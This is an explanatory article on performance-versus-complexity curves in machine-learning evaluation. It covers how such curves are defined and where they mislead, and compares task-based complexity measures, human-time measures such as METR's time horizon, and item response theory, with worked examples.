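# Performance-versus-complexity curves in machine-learning evaluation: how they are built and where they mislead

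## What a performance-complexity curve shows that a single score does not

A performance-complexity curve plots a machine-learning model's expected accuracy (vertical axis) against the complexity of its tasks (horizontal axis). Complexity can be any numerical measure of how demanding a task is, such as the number of steps in a puzzle or the minutes a skilled person needs. The usual alternative is a single average over a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks), which depends partly on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark's designers happened to include.

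Suppose two models are tested on a benchmark with five difficulty levels, each with the same number of tasks. Model A solves every task on the two easiest levels, half the tasks on level 3 and none on levels 4 and 5. Model B solves half the tasks on every level. Both average 50%. The table also gives two other mixes of the same levels, one easier and one harder.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
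|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B's accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of tasks, easier mix | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of tasks, harder mix | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 40% |

Model A scores 77.5% on the easier mix (40 plus 30 plus half of 15) and 22.5% on the harder mix, while Model B scores 50% on both. In general, A leads when levels 1 and 2 together hold more tasks than levels 4 and 5 together, trails when they hold fewer, and ties with B only when the numbers are equal.

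Real agents with similar success rates can differ in how predictable their failures are. In the 2022 conference paper *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues compared 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents look for rewards in a simulated 3D arena, on 99 of the simplest retrieval tasks. Two entrants, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes showed no clear relation to the reward's size or distance. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may be the better choice for deployment because its limits are predictable.

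They also describe how easily an average score can change when the agent has not. For example, an agent reaches its reward in half of 100 navigation trials, and the testers then add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of those, its score rises to 95%, even though it navigates no better than before. On a curve, the extra trials would only add data at the easy end.

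In practice, a model's overall score on a current benchmark is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. That score doesn't provide an informed estimate of the model's chance of solving any one AIME problem, even for someone who knows that the problem is very easy or very hard.

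### The engine analogy and where it is weak

Mechanical engineers have long used this kind of graph to judge engines. They plot power and torque against rotation speed, so a buyer can see where each engine works best and pick one for hauling and another for racing. In *Towards a performance characteristic curve for model evaluation*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to models that predict how messages spread on social networks. They complained that researchers claim every new model beats the earlier ones but rarely say whether the advantage holds everywhere or only under favourable conditions.

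The analogy is weakest at the horizontal axis. Two workshops can measure rotation speed in the same unit and agree on the result, but task complexity has no agreed unit. Xie and colleagues concede that choosing the quantity is "not straightforward", and that plotting accuracy directly against a complexity measure can produce a scatter of points with no consistent relationship.

One proposed universal unit of complexity is the logarithm of the number of computational steps that a search needs to find an acceptable way of doing the task. Hernández-Orallo (2018) proposes it in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, a note first circulated in 2015. The unit is principled, but calculating it requires first finding the best method for the task, which he calls the hardest part of the estimate. Single questions are a further problem because their difficulty depends on the solver's method. Dividing 13528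 by 13528 is easier than dividing 1252 by 626 for a solver with a shortcut for equal numbers, but a general division routine may need more steps for the first.

Changing the measure of complexity can also change which classifier does best. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) compared 419 classifiers on the iris dataset, which contains 150 flowers of three species. When they ordered the flowers by how many of each one's nearest neighbours belong to another species, a neural network had the largest area under its curve. A linear discriminant had the largest area when they instead ordered the flowers by how deep a decision tree must go to classify each one.

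A task can be demanding in several unrelated ways, so Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales, covering kinds of reasoning and knowledge among other things, and draw one curve per scale for each model. They give the example of a system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a task with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. Adding up the scales would instead predict success, because the abilities total 9 and the demands total 5.

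### The formal definition

Let f(t) be a model's success on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let h(t) be the value that the complexity measure gives the task. The curve is then

ψ(h) = E[ f(t) | h(t) = h ]

or, in words, the expected success over all tasks of difficulty h. Papers in this line call h "difficulty". It is safer to keep that word for how often solvers actually fail, and to treat h as a measure that may track failure well or badly.

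If p(h) is the share of a benchmark's tasks at each value of h, the average score is the sum of p(h) × ψ(h) over all values of h. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) gives this decomposition. The worked example changed p(h) but not ψ(h), which is why the same curve applies to a new mix of levels while the average has to be recalculated.

A performance-complexity curve carries over to another test only if the tasks within each level stay of the same kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't draw quite this conclusion, but they give an example that illustrates it, with two imaginary agents that each average 62.5% on 24 questions. One is reliable on easy questions and drops sharply after that. The other fails every question from one of four subject areas but does about equally well at low, medium and high difficulty, so its flat curve makes its successes look like luck.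 If the number of questions from that area were doubled at every level, the agent's whole curve would drop, even though the mix of difficulties had not changed.

If no two tasks share a value of h, every point on the graph is either 0 or 1, so Hernández-Orallo groups neighbouring values into intervals, or bins, and averages the results within each.

### Where the idea came from

He called the graph an "agent response curve" ("agent" meaning whatever takes the test) and credited it to a 2014 paper he wrote with two colleagues. They had adapted it from human testing. Trabin and Weiss (1979), in *The Person Response Curve*, trace the idea to two articles that the psychologist Charles Mosier published in 1940 and 1942. Mosier plotted one person's proportion of correct answers against the difficulty of the questions. When he compared one half of a test with the other, the position of a person's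 curve was fairly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.88, but the index of how gradually the curve fell had a reliability of only 0.55. Trabin and Weiss suspect that this low figure discouraged research on the subject for thirty years.

A bright but careless student and a careful average one can get the same total score but need different teaching, and people who evaluate models face a similar problem. A weak student who copies answers to hard questions, or a strong one who misreads easy questions in a second language, produces a curve with an unexpected shape. These concerns motivated a study in which 151 college students answered 216 vocabulary questions. A standard statistical model predicted the curves of more than 90% of them.

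*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), the most recent restatement, gives much the same definition as above. It argues that two systems with the same mean and different curves are not equivalent, because one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The mean alone gives both systems the same score and cannot predict what happens when the mix of difficulties shifts. This argument correctly establishes that the mean is insufficient, but it does not establish that a single curve is sufficient. The agent with the missing subject area shows why a curve can also fall short.

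Dhar and colleagues also summarize the curve's shape in a number. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had defined a quantity called spread, which is zero for a model that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing harder. With each level in the worked example one unit wide, Models A and B have the same area under their curves, 2.5, but A's spread is 0.5 and B's is 2.5. "Generality" is one divided by spread, so A is five times as general as B. Dhar and colleagues say they follow this definition, but their formula measures how far a model's successes lie from their average difficulty. By that formula, a model that is flawless only up to difficulty 4 is one-eighth as general as a model that is flawless only up to difficulty 1. The 2021 definition is the better one to use because it gives both of these models zero spread.

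### Two curves that look similar

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training, whereas a performance-complexity curve shows how the same trained model performs as its tasks get harder. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, define one kind of learning curve over the number of training examples and another over the time or number of iterations spent training on a fixed set of examples. Practitioners use learning curves to decide whether more data is worth paying for, or when to stop a training run.

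Each point on a learning curve is an average over the whole range of inputs, so it has the same weakness as any single score. If Models A and B were the same system before and after a month of further training, the learning curve between them would be flat.

The item characteristic curve is easier to mistake for a performance-complexity curve. It comes from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that uses right and wrong answers to estimate solvers' abilities and the difficulties of items (individual scored questions) together. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares the two graphs. The item characteristic curve shows how performance on a single item changes with the solver's ability, so it normally rises. The performance-complexity curve, which the paper calls the agent characteristic curve, normally falls because it shows how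 one agent performs as items get harder. IRT puts ability and difficulty on the same scale (leaving guessing aside, an agent of ability 4 has an even chance of answering an item of difficulty 4 correctly), and the two graphs are close to mirror images.

*Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests* (Carroll, 1990) gives item curves and agent curves the same mathematical form, on the assumption that all the items in a test are equally sensitive to ability and equally easy to guess. Drawing an item's curve requires results from many solvers, but an agent's curve requires only one solver tested on many items, so a laboratory with a single model can draw it if the complexity measure comes from somewhere else. A steep item curve means that the question separates weak solvers from strong ones, while a steep agent curve means that the model's limit is easy to locate.

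### Two meanings of "collapse"

Xie and colleagues report as a success that their data points "collapse into a single curve". Data collapse means that results from different settings fall on one curve after the analyst rescales the axes. For example, a model might score 90%, 50% and 10% on puzzles of 4, 8 and 12 steps in one setting, and the same three scores on puzzles of 8, 16 and 24 steps in another. The scores form two curves when plotted against steps. If the analyst divides the steps by 8 in the first setting and by 16 in the second, the scores sit at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in both, and the two curves become one.

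Many papers on language models use "collapse" to mean a steep fall in accuracy to near zero as tasks get more complex. "Accuracy breakdown" is a clearer name, because "data collapse" means that curves from different settings coincide after rescaling. Either can happen without the other. Gently sloping curves can still show perfect data collapse, and a model can break down in three settings at three unrelated points that no sensible rescaling brings together.

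### The order of the work

Building and using a curve takes five steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

1. Measure. Choose a complexity measure, give every task or dataset a value on it, and check that the model does in fact fail more often as the value rises.
2. Fit. Average the scored attempts within bins, or pass a smooth curve through them, and read off features such as the 50% point, the complexity at which the curve predicts success half the time.
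3. Rescale. If the results come from settings that differ in size or length, look for a change of axes that puts them all on one curve.
4. Test. Find out whether that single curve is real, for instance by seeing whether it predicts results that played no part in choosing the axes.
5. Compare. Set the curves of different models against each other on the same axis, and say over which range of complexity each one leads.

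## Measuring complexity from the task itself

The simplest complexity measures use only the task. An evaluator can calculate them before any person or model attempts the task, so they work for newly generated tasks and for tasks that every solver fails. However, they aren't guaranteed to track difficulty. The evaluator has to check that link separately, and in several recent studies it was weak or uneven.

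### Size and number of steps

A size parameter counts the parts of the input, such as the numbers in a list or the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A larger input gives the solver more to read and keep track of, so it should fail more often.

A task's size is easy to control, but the same increase in size can add very different amounts of work in different tasks. An efficient sorting method is usually estimated to need n × log₂ n comparisons for n numbers, which is about 12 for 5 numbers and 33 for 10. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so going from 5 disks to 10 raises the minimum from 31 moves to 1,023.

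One way to measure a task's complexity is to count the steps in its solution. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, so models should fail more often on tasks with longer solutions. For computer programs, researchers can measure the length of the execution trace, the record of every instruction that runs on a particular input. A loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n has the same few lines of code for any n, but its trace grows with n.

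Measures taken from the code and from the trace can give different results. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) profiles three sets of programs, which were written by people, translated by a language model, and produced by a fuzzer (a tool that generates random test programs). The fuzzer's programs had much higher medians than the other two sets on program size, nesting and branching, but not on trace length. A benchmark that mixed the three sets would rank them differently depending on which measure its designers chose.

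Counting steps treats all steps as equally hard. The moves in the Tower of Hanoi follow a repeating pattern, whereas a single step in a mathematical proof may need a new idea. The count also depends on the method used to solve the task, as in the division example in the previous section.

### Running time of the best algorithm

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input, n. Doubling the input roughly doubles the work for an O(n) problem and quadruples it for an O(n²) problem. For NP-hard problems, the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best algorithm's running time is an attractive measure of complexity because it doesn't depend on one solver's choice of method and it puts very different tasks on one scale.

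In *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) concluded that running time is a meaningful way to classify tasks for language models. They treated the models as machines for executing algorithms and sorted 17 main tasks by running time into five levels, from finding the largest number in a list to the travelling salesman problem. They kept input lengths within a narrow range so that a higher level would not simply mean a longer input.

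In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later found little connection between running time and the work that models do. They gave five open-weight models twelve classic problems, several of them also in Qi and colleagues' set. Each model received 32 instances of each problem at each of ten input sizes from 10 to 100, for a total of 3,840 instances. The models had to reason in text, without running code, and the researchers counted the tokens (word fragments) they wrote. The averages below cover all five models and all ten sizes.

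| Problem | What the model must find | Worst-case running time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sum | Four numbers that add up to a target | O(n³) | 1,968 |
| Subset sum | Any set of numbers that adds up to a target | O(2ⁿ), NP-hard | 3,508 |
| Maximum subarray | The largest sum of neighbouring numbers | O(n) | 4,411 |
| Sorting | The whole list in order | O(n log n) | 5,466 |
| Four sum closest | Four numbers whose sum is nearest to a target | O(n³) | 10,926 |

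The rank correlation between running time and tokens used across the twelve problems, calculated separately for each model, ranged from 0.008 to 0.213. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With only twelve problems, a correlation of 0.2 has a rough 95% range of −0.4 to 0.7, so these figures alone can't rule out a moderate link.

The individual counterexamples are more informative. Nemotron-253B, the largest of the five models, needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum for lists of 80 numbers, even though sorting is one of the fastest problems for a computer to solve and subset sum is NP-hard. On the four sum closest problem, with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the same model's accuracy did not fall steadily as the lists grew.

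Long answers explain much of the sorting result. If a model gets each number right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a four-number four-sum answer right 96% of the time but a sorted list of 100 numbers only 37% of the time. Wu and colleagues also found that answer length had a higher average correlation (0.60) than running time (0.28) with their own measure of complexity, which is based on the tokens a model needs.

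Search problems can be easier than their running times suggest because models can take shortcuts. A worst-case bound describes a method that is guaranteed to work on the least favourable input. A model doesn't need that guarantee, because it can try some promising combinations and stop when one hits the target. Longer lists may even help, because they offer more combinations that could hit the target. A list of 10 numbers contains 210 groups of four, and a list of 100 contains 3,921,225. Instances of an NP-hard problem can also be easy. In Wu and colleagues' sample subset-sum question, the list is 96, 11, 82, 59 and 54, the target is 302, and the answer is the whole list.

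Four sum closest has the same running time as four sum, but it took more than five times as many tokens, probably because it has no obvious stopping point. No four numbers add up to the target, so a model that finds a close sum still has to consider whether a closer one exists. Even so, Wu and colleagues suggest that models narrow such searches to a few plausible candidates, which would make accuracy depend only weakly on the length of the list.

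Tokens are a measure of effort, and a complexity measure has to track failure. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, report accuracy directly, for six models on 40 tasks. When the models reasoned in ordinary language, accuracy was far out of order:

| Running time | Reasoning in language | Writing code that Python then runs |
|---|---|---|
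| O(1) | 46% | 86% |
| O(n) | 5% | 8% |
| O(n log n) | 0% | 0% |
| O(n²) | 10% | 39% |
| NP-hard | 18% | 70% |

Some of this disorder may come from how the benchmark was built, since the classes contain different numbers of tasks and the instances differ in size. But the last column also shows how much difficulty depends on the solver's tools. Accuracy on NP-hard problems rose from 18% to 70% when Python ran the models' programs with an optimisation library available, even though the problems' running-time class was the same.

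### The structure of code

For tasks that involve programs, evaluators often borrow measures from software engineering. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. If the program is drawn as a graph with E arrows, N boxes and P separate parts, it equals E − N + 2P. In practice, tools start at 1 and add 1 for each decision point, so a function with one loop and one "if" scores 3. Nesting depth measures how many levels deep these structures sit inside one another, so it is 2 if the "if" is inside the loop. Halstead volume multiplies the number of symbols in the code by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct symbols. A function with 50 symbols, 16 of them distinct, has a volume of 50 × 4 = 200.

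The case for these measures is that a program with a more elaborate structure is harder to trace, because there are more alternatives to follow and more conditions to remember. Several studies support this. Coding problems in *DynaCode* (2025) became consistently harder as the cyclomatic complexity of the reference solution rose. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), models translated Python programs into TLA+, a language for checking system designs, and succeeded less often as cyclomatic complexity, loop depth and the number of variables increased.

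*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, September 2026) shows the clearest decline. It tested how well two models could predict the output of 300 Python functions, grouped into low, medium and high bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 93.5%, 80.0% and 52.8% in the three bands, and CodeLlama-7b scored 87.0%, 69.2% and 47.2%. All four structural measures correlated negatively with correct answers, with coefficients between −0.33 and −0.43.

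It is less clear that structure caused the decline, because the bands also differ in where their functions came from. All of the high-complexity functions, and none of the low-complexity ones, came from LeetCode, a collection of programming puzzles, or BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark chosen to be demanding. Comparing these two sources suggests that origin also matters. If structure alone determined difficulty, LeetCode should be slightly harder, because high-complexity functions make up 80% of its set and 71% of the BigCodeBench-Hard set. But DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 65% on LeetCode and 47% on BigCodeBench-Hard, and CodeLlama showed a similar gap, though the samples are small (60 and 34 functions).

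Length is another possible explanation. Longer programs tend to contain more branches, which is why *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) measures lines of code alongside cyclomatic complexity. Researchers studying software defects have long faced the same problem. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes earlier work in which most of a standard set of code metrics stopped predicting faults once researchers controlled for size. In a review of 72 studies, ranking modules by their number of lines matched or beat most of the sophisticated prediction methods.

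Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They put all four measures into one regression, including Halstead volume, which grows with length, and each measure still had a negative effect. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, each extra unit of cyclomatic complexity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.66. The regression had no separate term for lines of code or for the source of each function, so it doesn't fully rule out either explanation.

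Structural measures do worse when the model has to work from a description in ordinary language. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested 24 models on writing post-conditions, which are checks on a program's output. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the post-condition would check that the output is in the list and that no other number exceeds it. Each model had ten attempts at each of 40 tasks. The researchers rated each task by the cyclomatic complexity of a correct answer they had written by hand, and counted values up to 5 as "low".

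More models failed the high-complexity tasks overall, and one was too hard for all 24. But many models also failed on at least three low-complexity tasks, and at least three high-complexity tasks caused few failures. Sorting the tasks by the kind of logic they needed identified the hardest ones better, though this classification also had exceptions. The ten tasks that the most models failed all required an explicit loop or recursion.

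Part of the difficulty came from the wording of the task descriptions. The task that no model solved asks for the string with the longest "stutter", defined as a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 came close, but their answers also counted runs of digits, such as "11". Another task says to replace runs of spaces with a dash, and some of Claude 3.7's answers treated a vertical tab as a space. Prasetya and colleagues concede that this description was arguably ambiguous. Cyclomatic complexity is calculated from the finished code, so it doesn't measure difficulty caused by the description.

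### Level in the hierarchy of formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, and the Chomsky hierarchy ranks these languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Higher levels require more flexible memory, so a model that struggles to keep track of information should fail more often there. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 115 tasks and 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of tasks that models got entirely right. A stack is a memory in which only the most recently stored item is available.

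| Level | Memory needed | Example of a language | Average of 12 models | o3 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount | Strings with an even number of a's | 22% | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack | Some a's, then as many b's | 13% | 21% | 7% | 21% |
| Non-deterministic context-free | A stack, plus guessing | Even-length palindromes | 16% | 29% | 19% | 19% |
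| Context-sensitive | Space proportional to the input | Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 10% | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Recursively enumerable | Unlimited | Programs that eventually stop | 11% | 22% | 22% | 13% |

Dong and colleagues describe performance as "strictly stratified" by level, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Average accuracy is about twice as high on regular languages as on the top two levels. Accuracy does not fall consistently in between, and Qwen3-235B is the only one of the 12 models whose accuracy falls at every step. Each level has 15 to 29 tasks, so a single task can move a score by 3 to 7 percentage points, and the small reversals may be noise.

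GPT-5's score of 7% on deterministic context-free tasks is a larger exception, and much of it seems to come from the scoring. Each task has several parts, and a model gets credit only if every part is right. The dip disappears when the parts are scored separately, with GPT-5 answering 46% correctly at that level, compared with 41% and 44% at the next two levels.

The hierarchy also doesn't measure how much work a task takes. Checking whether a string of 10,000 letters has an even number of a's is a regular task, but it takes more steps than checking that "aabbcc" has runs of equal length, which is a context-sensitive task. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply as inputs get longer, so length can matter as well as level.

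Even assigning a level can be difficult. In one of their printed examples, the model must simulate a machine of the context-sensitive type on the string "abba" and report the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks the machine makes. The machine is more powerful than it needs to be, because it recognises even-length palindromes and a stack is enough for that. The model's actual task is to follow each step accurately.

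### Tasks that have no single scale

Some tasks have no convincing measure of this kind. In *SPHINX*, Alam, Chae and colleagues (2025) built a generator for 25 types of visual puzzle. Many types have obvious settings to adjust, such as the number of shapes or the size of a grid, but symmetry puzzles do not. The difficulty of spotting a symmetry depends on the particular shapes and their arrangement, so the researchers judged that a single number would be ambiguous. They excluded such tasks from their complexity analysis, which covered 17 of the 25 types.

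For the tasks they kept, they converted the settings to a scale from 0 to 1 and called everything below 0.75 easy and the rest hard. Every model they tested was less accurate on the hard puzzles.

Dropping the other eight tasks was better than inventing a number for them, but it narrows what the result covers. The omitted tasks may include some of the hardest. People did worst, with 48.4% accuracy, on a symmetry task in which they had to find the odd one out among four repeating patterns. An evaluator who excludes tasks should report their scores separately, because the curve doesn't cover them.

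### Testing a candidate measure

For a complexity measure to be usable, failures should become steadily more common as measured complexity rises. The evaluator should divide the tasks into bins and check, for each model separately, that accuracy falls from each bin to the next. An overall correlation or a comparison of only the simplest and most complex bins can hide reversals in the middle, as the formal-language results show. Listing the tasks whose results are far from their bin's average also helps. In the post-condition study, reading individual failures revealed wording problems that no measure of the code could have detected.

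The relation should also survive a control for input length. Qi and colleagues' method is to keep length nearly constant while the measure varies. If the tasks already exist, the evaluator can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third quantity accounts for:

r = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the measure and failure, r₂ between the measure and length, and r₃ between length and failure. If r₁ is 0.4, r₂ is 0.8 and r₃ is 0.5, the partial correlation is zero. A correlation of 0.4, about the size that Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues found, could therefore come entirely from longer programs being harder.

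Format needs a similar check, because it can change which tasks a model fails without changing the complexity measure. Wu and colleagues tried six versions of their prompt and, for each, ranked the twelve problems by the best accuracy that models reached. Five of the rankings each had an average correlation of 0.85 to 0.88 with the other rankings. The sixth, from a prompt that told models to put each item of a list on its own line, averaged 0.75. Repeating part of a test in a second format shows how much of a curve's shape depends on format.

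Finally, a given value should mean the same thing across task types. An evaluator can check this by comparing failure rates on tasks of different types that have the same value. Many measures will fail this check, since ten disks and ten numbers are not equally demanding, and neither are two O(n³) problems. Converting each type's settings to a scale from 0 to 1, as Alam and colleagues did, makes the numbers look comparable but does not make a 0.75 in one puzzle as hard as a 0.75 in another. A measure that works only within one type of task is still useful if the evaluator draws a separate curve for each type.

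## Measuring difficulty from the results of people and models

Evaluators can also use data from people or models to place tasks on the horizontal axis. They can time skilled people, ask experts to rate difficulty, estimate difficulty from models' right and wrong answers, or count the tokens that models use. These measures can capture sources of difficulty that a count of steps or branches misses, such as an ambiguous description, but every value depends on which people or models solved or rated the tasks.

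### Human time and human ratings

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, orders tasks by the time a skilled person needs to finish them. Its main measure of a model is the time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's data as covering 170 tasks, from single-step computer operations to AI research problems. The times come from people who knew the field but had no prior knowledge of the task. These times are easy to interpret, but they are expensive to collect and noisy enough to distort a curve.

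"Human time" also has more than one meaning. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, puts each task in one of four broad bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Cybench, a set of computer-security contest problems, uses the time the first human solvers took, which is probably much less than a typical expert would need. Plotting Cybench and METR tasks on one axis without correcting for this would make the Cybench tasks look too easy.

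Ratings take less work to collect, because a judge only has to read the task. Common ratings are school grade, an expert's label of easy, medium or hard, and the type of thinking a question requires, from recalling a fact to evaluating an argument. Judges can also compare questions in pairs, so they don't have to agree on a scale.

### Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

The strongest evidence that difficulty measured from models' results tracks human completion time comes from METR's tasks. Liu and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from models' successes and failures and found that a straight line fitted its relationship with the logarithm of human time well, with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

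*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on a larger collection of 1,676 tasks and found a weaker link, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The range of tasks may explain part of the gap, because METR's tasks run from seconds to hours, and a wide range makes any correlation look stronger. If the scatter around METR's line stayed the same but the tasks had only a quarter of the spread in difficulty, R² would drop from 0.81 to about 0.21, which is a correlation of 0.46.

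Within a single benchmark, human measures of difficulty often don't match difficulty for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 language models per dataset. On ARC, a set of school science questions, grade level and expert ratings had weak positive correlations with difficulty for models. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, most human measures had no correlation or a negative one. Measures taken from the solution were also inconsistent. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but at −0.08 on the harder MATH set.

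Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *EIP*. They asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs, and compared the majority view with difficulty scores calculated from the answers of 30 models. The two agreed on 90% of the pairs. Individual judges agreed with the scores far less often, one on only 37% of pairs, so much of the agreement appears only when their judgments are combined. Seventy pairs is also a small sample compared with the thousands of questions in Kordi and colleagues' datasets.

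Some studies compare model results with "human difficulty" ratings that were themselves produced by a model. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions for 35 models and their "human-rated" difficulty. The ratings come with DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and according to Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o assigned them using guidelines written for human competitions. This matters because models are poor at estimating what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual difficulty for students, and the older GPT-4.1's had a correlation of 0.44. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

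Outside mathematics and science, the evidence is also mixed. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested 31 models on sentences that people tend to misread. The models had difficulty with them too, but their average accuracy differed from people's by 17 percentage points on garden-path sentences (which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation) and by 33 to 37 points on the other types. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that, in marking children's short answers, the questions on which human markers disagreed were not reliably the ones that models marked badly. Human markers often disagree because the marking scheme is vague, whereas a child's spelling can cause models to make errors.

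Human labels do have the advantage of staying the same as models improve. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple classifiers to read a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models. For problems from a school mathematics competition, the readings correlated with human labels at about 0.88. Difficulty calculated from models' own results was much harder to read. During further training of one small model, the signal for human difficulty grew stronger while the one for model-derived difficulty faded. But a model can encode human difficulty without failing on the problems people find hard.

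The time people take to complete a task is a reasonable measure of difficulty when tasks range from seconds to hours, but a poor one for ranking questions by difficulty within a single benchmark.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

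P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The three-parameter model adds c, the chance of guessing correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The table gives three models' chances of success on an item with difficulty 1, discrimination 2 and four answer options, so c is 0.25.

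| Model's ability θ | One parameter | Two parameters | Three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 91% |

When the formula includes guessing, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, b, succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, and an ability of about 0.65 is enough for an even chance. Some analysts add a fourth parameter, which *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calls a feasibility ceiling, for items that even very able models sometimes miss.

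Ability and difficulty are both unknown, so the software searches for the values that make the whole table of answers most probable. One method is to alternate between estimating difficulties and estimating abilities. Suppose three models have provisional abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and only the weakest fails a certain item. Under the one-parameter model, a difficulty of 0 gives this pattern a probability of 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.27. A difficulty of −0.8 gives 0.55 × 0.69 × 0.86, or 0.33, which is the highest probability any difficulty can give, so the software assigns the item that difficulty. After doing this for every item, it holds the difficulties fixed, re-estimates the abilities in the same way, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

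At the best value of b, the expected number of solvers equals the actual number. In the example, the three chances of success (0.45, 0.69 and 0.86) add up to 2. If every model attempts every item, the one-parameter model therefore ranks items exactly as a count of failures would. It is more useful when models have attempted different items, because it accounts for the strength of the models that tried each one. Liu and colleagues, for example, had results for only 51% of their model–task pairs.

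This property casts doubt on one published comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that ranking by number of failures agreed with their human judges on 62.9% of pairs, while ranking by the one-parameter model agreed on 50%, which is chance level. With a complete table, the two rankings should be the same apart from ties. The gap probably comes from ties or the fitting procedure, so it isn't good evidence against IRT.

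The two-parameter model can change the ranking of models as well as items. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on items with different discrimination. For example, if one model solves an item with a discrimination of 2 and fails one with 0.5, while another does the reverse, the first gets the higher ability estimate because the item it solved counts four times as much.

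IRT difficulty has no natural unit or zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so a difficulty of 1.3 means nothing outside the analysis that produced it. Liu and colleagues solved this by tying the scale to METR's human times. On their scale, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a task should take a person by 2.26, so a task three units harder should take about 11.5 times as long. This let them express models' abilities in minutes, even for benchmarks that have no human times, and they estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every six months.

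Liu and colleagues call this independent validation of METR's figure of about seven months. It is only partly independent, because the conversion into minutes comes from METR's tasks.

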